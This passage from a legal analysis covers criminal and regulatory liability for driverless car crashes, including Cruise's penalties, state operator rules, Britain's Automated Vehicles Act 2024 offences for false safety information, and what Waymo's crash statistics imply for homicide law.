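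The other consequences cost Cruise far more. It settled with the pedestrian for at least $8 million, at least 16 times the criminal fine, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, ABC News reported. California's utilities regulator could have sought the same amount, and Cruise offered it $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and then 24 percent of its workforce did, according to the autonomous vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman (2024).

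| Who acted | Consequence for Cruise | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Suspended its driverless permits | The cars' safety and the failure to disclose the dragging |
| Cruise, under NHTSA's recall rules | Recalled software in 950 cars | The pullover after a collision |
| The pedestrian | Settlement of at least $8m | Her injuries |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Incomplete information |
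| NHTSA | $1.5m and at least two years of closer oversight | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a deferred prosecution agreement | The false report |

### If the pedestrian had died

Prosecutors would probably have started with the Nissan's driver, who hit the pedestrian first and fled. Blaming the Cruise car would have been a poor defence to the second collision, since another car may well run over someone knocked into its lane. It would have been a stronger defence to what happened next, because it is harder to foresee that a car will stop on top of a person and then drive off again. The driver's lawyers could also have pointed out that she was crossing against the light.

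In California, vehicular manslaughter applies to deaths caused in "driving a vehicle", and ordinary negligence is enough for the misdemeanour version. Involuntary manslaughter, which covers most other careless killings, requires criminal negligence and excludes acts "committed in the driving of a vehicle". Prosecutors could therefore have won a misdemeanour conviction against Cruise by proving ordinary negligence if a court held that the company was driving, but would have had to prove criminal negligence if it held that no person or company was.

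Being a company would not have protected Cruise from either charge. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started, and paid a fine of about $3.5 million.

The evidence of ordinary negligence looks fairly strong. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because a stopped car blocks traffic, but it is extremely dangerous if someone is under the car. A company running robotaxis in a crowded city should have considered that. Gross negligence would have been much harder to prove, because Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian and the failure followed an unusual sequence of events. Prosecutors would also have needed medical evidence that the dragging contributed substantially to her death, since two cars had already hit her.

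The car had no safety driver who could be charged, as Rafaela Vasquez was after the Uber crash. Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona, and according to an interviewer's notes, one of them saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps. Another saw the car when it was already pulling over. Neither seems to have ordered the manoeuvre or had a realistic chance to stop it. An individual engineer would have been as difficult to convict as the engineers at Uber, because any death would have resulted from several errors in different parts of the system.

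### Who counts as the operator

Traffic laws assume that every moving car has a driver or operator. States that allow driverless cars have had to decide who that is, and their answers differ.

| State | Who is responsible when nobody is in the driver's seat |
|---|---|
| California | Whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage" is the operator |
| Georgia | Whoever causes the car to move with the system engaged is the operator |
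| Texas (2017 law) | The owner of the automated driving system is the operator, but only for traffic and motor vehicle laws |
| North Carolina | The car's registered owner answers for moving violations |
| Florida | The automated driving system itself is the operator |

These definitions matter little for most robotaxis when the same company owns the car, sends it out and runs the software. California's wording still leaves some doubt, because the person who causes the technology to engage could be the company, an employee who releases the car from the depot or, on a very broad reading, a passenger who presses a start button.

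The definitions would matter more to someone who bought a driverless car for private use. In North Carolina, the buyer would be responsible for the car's moving violations even while asleep at home. The Texas rule might spare the buyer, but it is unclear who owns the "system" when the buyer owns the car and the manufacturer keeps the rights to the software. The buyer could face more than a fine, because a traffic violation can also be one element of a homicide offence, as in California, although prosecutors there would still have to prove that the defendant was negligent.

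Florida's rule has the opposite weakness. If the system is the only operator, there may be no person or company to convict of a driving offence, because a court cannot fine or imprison software. The rule formally applies to Florida's traffic chapter, and vehicular homicide is in a different chapter, so prosecutors could argue that the company operated the car for the purposes of that offence, or charge ordinary manslaughter. Either way, a court would have to settle the question after a death.

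Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, see a similar uncertainty in level 3 cars, where a human sits at the wheel but may look away. They warn in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) that a carmaker's description of its system does not bind a court. Mercedes-Benz designed its level 3 system so that a driver could read a book, but a court could still hold that driver responsible for what the software did. It is also unclear when responsibility returns to the driver after the car asks them to take over. The ten-second grace period in international rules has no force in the United States, and the software may already have put the car in a position nobody could recover from. Widen and Koopman also ask whether the manufacturer is liable if the driver is not, for example when an automated car runs a red light and kills someone.

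Their warning about drivers is most convincing for minor offences. Speeding requires no fault, so a level 3 driver would have little defence if the law treated them as driving. Homicide requires at least negligence, and it is hard to call someone negligent for using a system as its maker intended. A jury might still do so, because in experiments, people have blamed the human most even when automation made a crash difficult to avoid. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that some carmakers have retreated from level 3 because of the liability risk. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would not settle the matter because it creates no new liability rules.

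### California's notices of noncompliance

Before 1 July 2026, Californian police who saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn had nobody to ticket. They can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the aim was "to address the gap in how moving violations are handled".

The officer can leave the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as a danger to others. A company that fails to forward it can lose its permit. Once the DMV has the notice, it investigates and decides whether the company has to fix anything.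 If the company can't make the fix, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

A notice records an alleged violation. No prosecutor has to prove it, no judge rules on it, and the company isn't convicted or, according to the car site Wheelfront, fined. A human driver who made the same U-turn would face a penalty, so robotaxi companies are treated more leniently for a single mistake. But the same software drives the whole fleet, and a fine meant for one driver would do little to correct it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that also let the department limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or driving in bad weather. In November 2026 Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every city after California's regulators became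 involved over two incidents, according to Weaver's *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (2026).

Notices could still help prove knowledge in a later criminal case, much as California's warnings to convicted drunk drivers do. A manufacturer that had received 20 notices about cars failing to yield to pedestrians would struggle to deny knowing about the fault. A notice is an unproven allegation and therefore weaker evidence than a conviction, but the manufacturer's duty to forward each one would at least show that it had received them.

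### Deaths since the Cruise crash

Several people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, but in the two cases below a human-driven vehicle caused or contributed to the death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another vehicle. NBC Bay Area reporter Bigad Shaban called it the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle struck him less than a second later and drove off, and police looked for its driver, according to Boing Boing (2025).

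A death in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began much as the Cruise crash had. A man stepped into the road, and an SUV hit him and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the company's account that its car had detected the man from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph in case he crossed its path, and that it stopped immediately after he struck its left rear. Police said nobody was at fault, although the SUV was apparently travelling at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

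No prosecutor appears to have charged Waymo or any of its staff over these deaths, and the known facts gave little reason to. A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 came closer to testing the law, because a Waymo struck a child, who had only minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. If the child had died, prosecutors would have had no other motorist to pursue and would have had to decide whether anyone at Waymo, or the company itself, had been driving.

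## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British Parliament tried to settle in advance who is criminally responsible for a death caused by a driverless car, a question American courts have yet to settle. Under the Act, if a car drives badly while driving itself, neither the person in the driving seat nor the company responsible for the software is guilty of a driving offence. But the company commits a crime if it gives the government false or incomplete safety information, and it faces a more serious charge if someone then dies in the kind of crash that the missing information would have warned about.

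The Act became law in May 2024, but the system it creates is not yet operating. The Act largely follows *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report of a four-year review by Britain's two Law Commissions, official bodies that advise on law reform, one for Scotland and the other for England and Wales.

### Who is responsible for what

Under the Act, the transport secretary decides in advance whether a car can drive itself, and in which places and conditions. To pass the self-driving test, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot fail the test, so their users are still ordinary drivers in law. The Act also makes it a crime for a business to market driver assistance in a way that could lead drivers to think they don't need to watch the road.

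The Act creates three roles:

- The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who could take the controls but is not using them, because the authorised software is driving.
- The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company responsible for how the car drives. It may be the carmaker, the software developer or a joint venture between them.
- The *licensed operator* oversees journeys that need no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi rides, and must detect and deal with problems along the way. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare the role to a bus operator's.

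A robotaxi company that develops its own software could hold both company roles.

### The user-in-charge

Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge does not commit any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". This immunity covers speeding, running a red light, and causing death by careless or dangerous driving.

The immunity can continue briefly after the person takes over. Suppose the software hands over control as the car enters a 50 mph zone at 70 mph. The person is then speeding, but they are immune if the software caused the speeding and they go on to drive as a careful and competent driver would.

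If the car needs a human to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The period for responding must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. When the period ends, the car gives a second alert and the user's immunity stops. A user who sleeps through both alerts is again liable as a driver, and could be charged with causing death by dangerous driving if the car then kills a motorcyclist. However, the car must also deal safely with an unanswered demand. If it fails to, for instance by swerving when it should have come to a controlled stop, the user keeps the immunity.

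Users who rely on the immunity must prove that they were in charge rather than driving, and that the transition period had not ended. That could be hard for a user who was reading at the time, so users will usually depend on data from the car. If they produce some evidence that the car mishandled an unanswered demand to take control, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did not.

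Under the Act, the car has to obey a police signal while the software is driving, and the user is not responsible for noticing it. The French ordinance does make the user responsible. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking when the user chooses to leave the car, or tampering with the car so that the software works where it is not authorised.

The user-in-charge must still be awake, licensed and fit to drive, and must not use a mobile phone. They are also responsible for the insurance, the condition of the car, the security of any load and children's seat belts. A drunk user-in-charge therefore commits a drink-driving offence. But if the car kills someone, the user-in-charge is not guilty of causing death by careless driving while drunk, because the immunity covers that offence.

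#### Death by use in a dangerous state

Dangerous driving normally includes driving a car that is obviously in a dangerous condition. The immunity removes that charge, so Parliament created a replacement offence. A user-in-charge commits it if, when they switched the software on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's condition made it dangerous to use in that way. If the dangerous condition causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

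A user who sets off in heavy rain on bald tyres could be guilty even if they never thought about the tyres. If a sound tyre picks up a nail an hour into the journey, the danger was not obvious at the start, so there is no offence.

A second new offence applies when a car has neither a person in a position to control it nor an authorised driverless system with a licensed operator. It covers, for example, a user who climbs into the back seat of a car that is authorised to drive itself only with a user-in-charge. If the car then kills someone, the user again faces up to life in prison. The user has a defence if they neither knew nor could reasonably have known the facts that made the journey illegal.

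### False and withheld safety information

Section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to self-driving entities and operators, and to companies applying to become either. A company commits an offence if it gives the transport secretary false or misleading safety information, or fails to supply safety information that the rules or a formal notice require. Safety information is anything that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the cars are likely to travel.

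Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone at the company knew the information was wrong or incomplete. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Knowledge divided among employees, a difficulty in the Boeing case, is therefore much less of an obstacle.

Anyone, including a junior engineer, commits an offence by destroying, altering or suppressing required safety information. For this offence, the prosecutor must prove that the person intended to keep accurate information from the government. The maximum sentence for all these offences is five years in prison.

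Section 25 creates the aggravated offence, with a maximum of 14 years. For a company that supplied misleading information or left something out, prosecutors must prove four things:

1. The company committed the section 24 offence.
2. Proper disclosure would have revealed a "heightened risk" of a particular kind of dangerous incident while the software was driving. A dangerous incident is one that carries an obvious risk of serious injury.
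3. A car was involved in an incident of that kind while the same software feature was driving.
4. Someone died or suffered serious injury as a result.

A risk is "heightened", even if it is not high, if a reasonable person with the proper information would have judged it greater than they would have from the information the company supplied. The company has a defence if it proves that, by the time of the incident, its offence no longer had any significant effect on the risk.

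#### Managers

A court can only fine a company, so the prison terms apply only to individuals. The government can require each company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for its safety information. If the company commits a section 24 offence, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The company's due diligence does not protect the individual, so a court could convict them even if it acquitted the company.

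Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, which roughly means that they agreed to it or deliberately ignored it. Senior managers include anyone with a significant role in running the company or the activity that the information concerns, so a head of safety testing could be liable without sitting on the board.

It is less clear whether these individuals face 14 years or only five. Section 25 applies to any "person" who has committed the basic offence, and sections 26 and 27 make the nominated individual and the conniving manager guilty of that offence. Together, the sections seem to expose both to the longer sentence, as the Law Commissions recommended. The Department for Transport, however, says in its notes that the company commits this form of the aggravated offence. The notes are not part of the Act, and a court would probably give more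 weight to the Act's wording, but no court has yet had to decide.

### A cyclist at dusk

Suppose a company applies to have a self-driving car authorised, and the rules require it to submit all its test results. In 500 test runs at dusk, the car failed to detect a cyclist 15 times. The company submits only its midday tests, in which the car detected every cyclist. The transport secretary authorises the car for use at any hour. Two years later, one of the cars fails to detect a cyclist at dusk and kills her.

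The omission is an offence under section 24. A reasonable person who saw the 15 failures would have perceived a greater risk to cyclists at dusk than someone who saw only the midday tests. The fatal crash was of that kind, so the company is guilty of the aggravated offence unless it can prove a defence. The prosecutor does not have to show that the transport secretary would have refused authorisation or limited the car to daylight. The first acquittals over Flight 447 resulted from that kind of uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise.

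If the cyclist instead dies at noon in bright sunshine, the aggravated charge fails, because the missing results contained nothing about crashes in good light. The company would still be guilty of the basic offence. The Law Commissions used a similar example, about night-time tests, and thought a company should not be responsible for a daytime death even if the car would never have been on the road had the regulator seen the results.

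Other changes to the original facts would have different effects:

| Changed fact | Effect on the aggravated charge |
|---|---|
| The car hits a tree at dusk and its passenger dies | Probably succeeds if the same sensor weakness was to blame |
| A software update had cured the weakness before the crash | The company probably has a defence, because the omission no longer affected the risk |
| The company had since disclosed the results, and the transport secretary left the authorisation in place | The company probably has the same defence |
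| A clerk deleted the results by mistake despite careful checks | Fails if the company proves due diligence |
| The company never tested the car at dusk | Fails, unless the rules required such tests or the company implied that it had done them |

The last row shows a weakness in the offence, because a company that avoids tests likely to produce unfavourable results has no such results to disclose. The government can address this by requiring particular tests, but it must first identify which tests are needed.

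The offence may also apply to a company that was merely unlucky. If the cyclist had swerved in front of the car too late for anyone to stop, the crash could still count as a collision with a cyclist at dusk. A court could avoid that result by defining the kind of incident more narrowly, as a collision that follows a failure to detect a cyclist.

The aggravated offence requires a crash after the omission. A company that left a crash out of its report, as Cruise did with the dragging in San Francisco, would commit only the basic offence unless a similar crash followed.

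### Why there is no driving homicide offence for companies

The Law Commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes". They thought a company should not face prosecution simply because a human driver would in the same situation. They also thought that penalising companies for problems that inevitably arise during development could stifle innovation, and that very harsh penalties might encourage managers to hide wrongdoing.

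They preferred regulatory sanctions. If a self-driving car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the car commits a "traffic infraction". The transport secretary can then impose a financial penalty on the company, order it to correct the problem or compensate road users, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Financial penalties can depend on turnover, so they could hurt a large manufacturer far more than the €225,000 fine that a French court imposed on Airbus. Withdrawing authorisation also takes every car with the same fault off the road.

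Regulators can do their job well only if they know what the company knows. The Law Commissions therefore recommended using the criminal law mainly against dishonesty and poor disclosure. They found that existing offences left gaps, especially when nobody had died. They also wanted to avoid a "radical asymmetry" between companies and human drivers, whom courts often imprison for causing death or serious injury.

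Their reasoning also addresses the worry, raised by the Air France case, that prosecutions discourage companies from recording safety problems. Under the British Act, a company has more to fear from concealing a bad result than from disclosing it, though an honest report could still help to prove manslaughter.

The aggravated offence departs somewhat from the no-blame approach. The Law Commissions included it because they wanted the death to be part of the charge and the victim to be central to the trial. English families had made much the same demand about careless drivers. The Law Commissions also considered manslaughter charges too uncertain, and expected that prosecutors would come under pressure to bring them if there were no aggravated offence.

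### The Corporate Manslaughter Act 2007

A company whose self-driving car kills someone can still face prosecution under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which requires a gross breach of a duty of care in which senior management played a substantial part. Companies generally owe road users this duty when they supply cars or run them commercially. A breach is gross if the company's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and jurors may consider whether its culture encouraged or tolerated the failure.

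The 2007 Act fills the gap only for the worst cases. A human driver who kills a cyclist through a moment's carelessness can go to prison for up to five years, but a company whose engineers make an equally ordinary mistake is not guilty of corporate manslaughter. The Act does not cover injuries, however severe, or make individual managers guilty. Prosecutors would have to charge managers separately with gross negligence manslaughter or, in Scotland, culpable homicide. According to the Law Commissions, there had been no prosecutions under the Act in Scotland by 2022.

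In the dusk example, a charge of corporate manslaughter would be realistic if directors had seen the 15 failures and approved the omission. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company's breach caused the cyclist's death, which the aggravated offence does not require. If the transport secretary compels someone to answer questions, prosecutors can use the answers against that person at a trial for the information offences, but not at a trial for manslaughter.

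Health and safety law covers less serious fault. Employers must protect the public from risks created by their business so far as is reasonably practicable, and a company can be guilty even if nobody is hurt. But the offence is exposing people to a risk, so the charge need not mention a death. The law firm Burness Paull argued for reform in *Automated vehicles navigating the road to regulatory reform*, warning that the public would expect the law to hold the right people accountable for a death and that existing law might not.

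### Objections from industry and from the other side

Of the 73 people and organisations that answered the Law Commissions' question about the proposed offences, 49 agreed with them, one disagreed, and the rest had reservations. Several companies thought prosecutors should have to prove that a defendant either knew the information was false or meant to mislead. The Law Commissions replied that a company knows what precautions it took, while a prosecutor may struggle to show what it failed to do. This is a good reason to make the company produce its records, but a weaker one for making a nominated individual who could go to prison prove their innocence.

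Two technology companies, Mobileye and Five AI, objected that the aggravated offence punishes a chance outcome, a problem known as moral luck. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, accepted that this was irrational but called it "part of our natural human moral compass". The objection applies equally to the offences of causing death by driving, so it would be odd to accept it only for companies.

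Critics on the other side can point out that the Act itself does not require companies to report new safety problems as soon as they discover them, as some respondents wanted. The Law Commissions thought this too heavy a burden, because it is hard to say when a suspicion becomes knowledge, and preferred that the regulator question companies regularly. A company that found a fault the day after answering might then have no duty to mention it until the next round. The Act does allow ministers to set stricter reporting rules by regulation.

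The Law Commissions also decided against making it a crime to bury important results in thousands of pages of data, although 50 of the 67 respondents on that point fully supported a duty to present information clearly. They feared that, after a crash, everyone would think the one relevant result should have been on the first page. They said the regulator should instead reject a badly organised application.

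Bereaved families may object more to how the Act treats honest companies. If a company discloses that its car sometimes misses cyclists at dusk and the transport secretary authorises it anyway, the company has not committed an information offence when a cyclist dies. Unless the case is bad enough for manslaughter or breaches health and safety law, the family may see a regulatory penalty but no criminal trial. The government shared in the decision to accept the risk, which is a reason not to blame the company alone, but that does not give the family a finding that anyone was at fault.

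### The careful and competent driver

The transport secretary cannot authorise any car as self-driving until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. In June 2026 the government published a draft statement in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

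Its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
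10. suit the territory where they operate

The draft sets the standard at the legal minimum, which is that of a careful and competent driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for a machine, while others thought a higher standard would delay cars that could save lives. Industry respondents added that nobody had defined a higher standard or worked out how to measure it.

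The lower standard is also hard to define. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a fairly demanding version, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft bases the standard on driving behaviour and sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The government argues that early deployments will be too small to produce statistically reliable results.

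English criminal law uses nearly the same phrase for human drivers, but a court judges a driver on the moments before a crash, and one lapse below the standard can be enough for a conviction. The transport secretary judges a self-driving car mainly on how it behaves in tests across many situations, so it could deserve authorisation and still make a mistake that a careful driver would not. The government suggests that the principles could also help regulators judge a collision afterwards, but the result would be a sanction rather than a conviction for careless driving.

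The consultation closed in September. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". The following month, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considered the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in London, including road danger and how the vehicles deal with emergency services. No government response to the consultation is known so far.

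Sections 24 and 25 did not take effect when the Act was passed, and no order is known to have brought them into force since. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until the principles are approved and the first car is authorised, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge, and anyone using a self-driving feature on the road is still legally the driver.

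## Deaths a driverless fleet can predict, and liability without fault

A driverless car can be safe enough for a regulator to approve and still kill someone. A company that runs enough of these cars can be almost certain that this will happen, and can estimate how often. Very few human drivers could make that prediction about their own driving. The prediction matters because, under the Model Penal Code, causing a death is murder if the person was practically certain that their conduct would cause one.

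### Six expected deaths

Suppose human drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, and a driverless fleet causes half as many. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause 12 deaths on average and the fleet would cause six. If the crashes are independent of each other, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events. The chance that the fleet causes no deaths is then e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent, so the chance that it causes at least one is about 99.75 percent.

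Read literally, the Code might make the operator guilty of murder even though its fleet halves the number of deaths. No court is known to have read it that way, and the law professor Kenneth Simons defends the usual view in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He separates statistical knowledge, that an activity will eventually harm someone, from individualised knowledge, that an act will harm a particular person. A firm that builds skyscrapers may be almost sure that some of its workers will be badly hurt, however careful it is, but hardly anyone would say that it injures them knowingly. Simons thinks statistical knowledge is usually much less culpable than individualised knowledge, and often not culpable at all.

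One reason is that statistical knowledge depends on how much activity we count together. A five-mile ride in the fleet has about a one in 33 million chance of killing someone. The operator can be almost certain of a death only because it runs 200 million such rides, and running more rides doesn't make any one of them more dangerous. If 100 small companies split the same cars and miles equally, each would have about a 6 percent chance of a death. None of them could predict one, though just as many people would die. It would be odd if merging the companies made them guilty of murder without adding any risk.

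The other reason is that the Code's definition of recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, while its definition of knowledge has no such limit, because there is rarely a good reason to kill a person you can identify. An operator that counted as killing knowingly would need a separate defence, that its conduct avoided a greater harm. American civil law deals with this problem by narrowing what counts as knowledge. The third Restatement of Torts suggests that defendants should be treated as knowing only if they are substantially certain of harming a particular victim, or someone in a small group within a limited area.

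### Known flaws and identifiable victims

The operator's position weakens once it knows about a specific flaw. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo's recall followed several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. An operator with reports like these knows how its cars might kill someone and roughly who the victims might be. A death is still far from practically certain, so a murder charge would fail. But the operator is aware of a particular risk that it could remove, which is the kind of awareness recklessness requires. It also can't justify the risk by pointing to the lives the fleet saves, because the fleet would save more without the flaw.

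Delay makes this worse, since each week that the company leaves the flaw in place, it decides again to accept the risk. Indiana's prosecutor had to build his case against Ford on a delay of just 41 days. A company that tries to fix a flaw and fails is in a better position, at least the first time. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that a software fix has not always solved the problem. In Austin, the school district reported in late 2025 that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update. A failed fix is not reckless in itself, but the company then knows that its first remedy left the danger in place.

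The children who board those buses also resemble the Restatement's small group in a limited area much more than the general public does. If a company were practically certain that its cars would kill a child on one of a few school routes within the year, and sent them there anyway, not knowing which child would die would be a poor defence, just as it would be for someone who planted a bomb at a bus stop. There is no evidence that any operator has been nearly that certain. If a known flaw killed someone, the realistic charges would be reckless or negligent homicide.

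### Permissible risk

In Germany the problem is sharper, because ordinary negligence is enough for a homicide conviction and any carmaker can foresee that its cars will kill people. German lawyers address this with the doctrine of permissible risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). Someone who takes part in an activity that society accepts for its benefits is not negligent merely because deaths are foreseeable, if they take the care the activity calls for. Ordinary driving is the classic example. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, has applied the doctrine to automated driving. On this view, a manufacturer may sell a car that will occasionally kill someone if it has reduced the danger as far as it reasonably can. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government also said that such cars should be approved only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers.

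A risk can stop being permissible when new information arrives. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had kept a leather spray on sale after customers reported serious breathing problems. Scientists had not identified the harmful ingredient, but the managers had enough reports to know that they should recall the product. A carmaker that ignored reports of a dangerous flaw could not expect much protection from an approval it had obtained before anyone knew of the flaw.

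American prosecutors would face a similar question when trying to prove that the risk was unjustifiable. In either country, a comparison between the fleet and human drivers would become evidence.

### Waymo's crash data

Waymo publishes a detailed comparison of this kind. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The first three rows of the table show numbers of crashes, calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

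| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from every company running automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for them. It doesn't adjust the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably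 makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The results vary by place and type of crash. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. It had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A robotaxi that drives cautiously can avoid turning across another vehicle's path, but it can do little about a distracted driver behind it.

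For a homicide case, the main gap is that Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the earlier example's rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have two deaths or fewer more than a third of the time by chance. Even over a billion miles, it would have six or fewer about 5 percent of the time. An operator could therefore run its cars for years without being able to prove from deaths alone that they were twice as safe as human drivers.

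The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted the cars' reliance on city roads mapped in advance. If Waymo cannot get the police report on a crash, it lists the severity as unknown, so the count of three serious crashes may be slightly low, though three more serious crashes would still leave a reduction of about 90 percent.

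Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars. It can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The data therefore can't show whether the cars meet a standard like Britain's, which is based on a careful and competent driver. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles did account for the age of the cars, and found that Waymo's had 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than vehicles from 2018 to 2021.

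Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. This is sensible for measuring safety, because fault is hard to establish and a good driver also avoids other people's mistakes. But the count is of limited use in a trial about a single crash. In the Dallas crash, an SUV threw a man into the path of a Waymo, and the police blamed nobody. If Waymo's data covered Dallas, that crash would still count against the company.

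A court could reasonably treat these figures as strong evidence that running the fleet is justified, at least on city streets, but they are much weaker evidence about a particular flaw. Jurors may also find them hard to weigh against a death. Waymo estimates that its cars have spared at least 841 people an injury, but nobody can identify them, and the victim's family will be in the courtroom.

### The Hand formula and one software update

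The usual test for a single precaution is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this formula, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < P × L. Strictly, the burden should be compared with the reduction in expected harm, since few precautions remove a risk altogether.

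Suppose the fleet in the example drives 20 million miles a week, and a flaw in how it recognises closed ramps accounts for two of the six deaths expected per billion miles. The flaw causes 0.04 expected deaths a week. American transport officials value preventing a death at a little over $13 million. At $13 million, the flaw costs about $520,000 a week. The operator can write and test a patch in ten weeks for $4 million, or in four weeks for $5 million. The table shows each precaution separately.

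| Precaution | Burden | Expected benefit | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and test the patch | $4m | 2 deaths avoided per billion miles, worth $26m | Yes |
| Release it after 4 weeks instead of 10 | $1m | 0.24 deaths avoided, worth $3.1m | Yes |
| Release it at once, untested, with a 20% risk of a new flaw that kills one person | $2.6m in expected harm | 0.16 deaths avoided, worth $2.1m | No |
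| Keep the cars away from roadworks for 4 weeks | $200,000 in longer journeys | Up to 0.16 deaths avoided, worth $2.1m | Yes |
| Take the whole fleet off the road for 4 weeks | Lost fares | None if human drivers replace it, as deaths rise by 0.48 | No |

Even with the flaw, the fleet causes 0.12 expected deaths a week, half the 0.24 that human drivers would cause over the same miles (last row), so grounding it would be the wrong response. Doing nothing would also be wrong, because the operator can avoid most of the danger for $200,000.

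A court would not have such neat numbers, because before the first death the operator might have only a handful of incidents to estimate the risk from. Failing the test also establishes only ordinary negligence. A homicide charge requires a gross deviation, which is easier to argue when a company refuses to spend $200,000 to avoid $2.1 million of harm than when the two amounts are close. A company that puts the calculation in writing also risks jurors seeing the document as they saw Ford's memo, even if the company acted on the result.

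### Should machines face a stricter standard?

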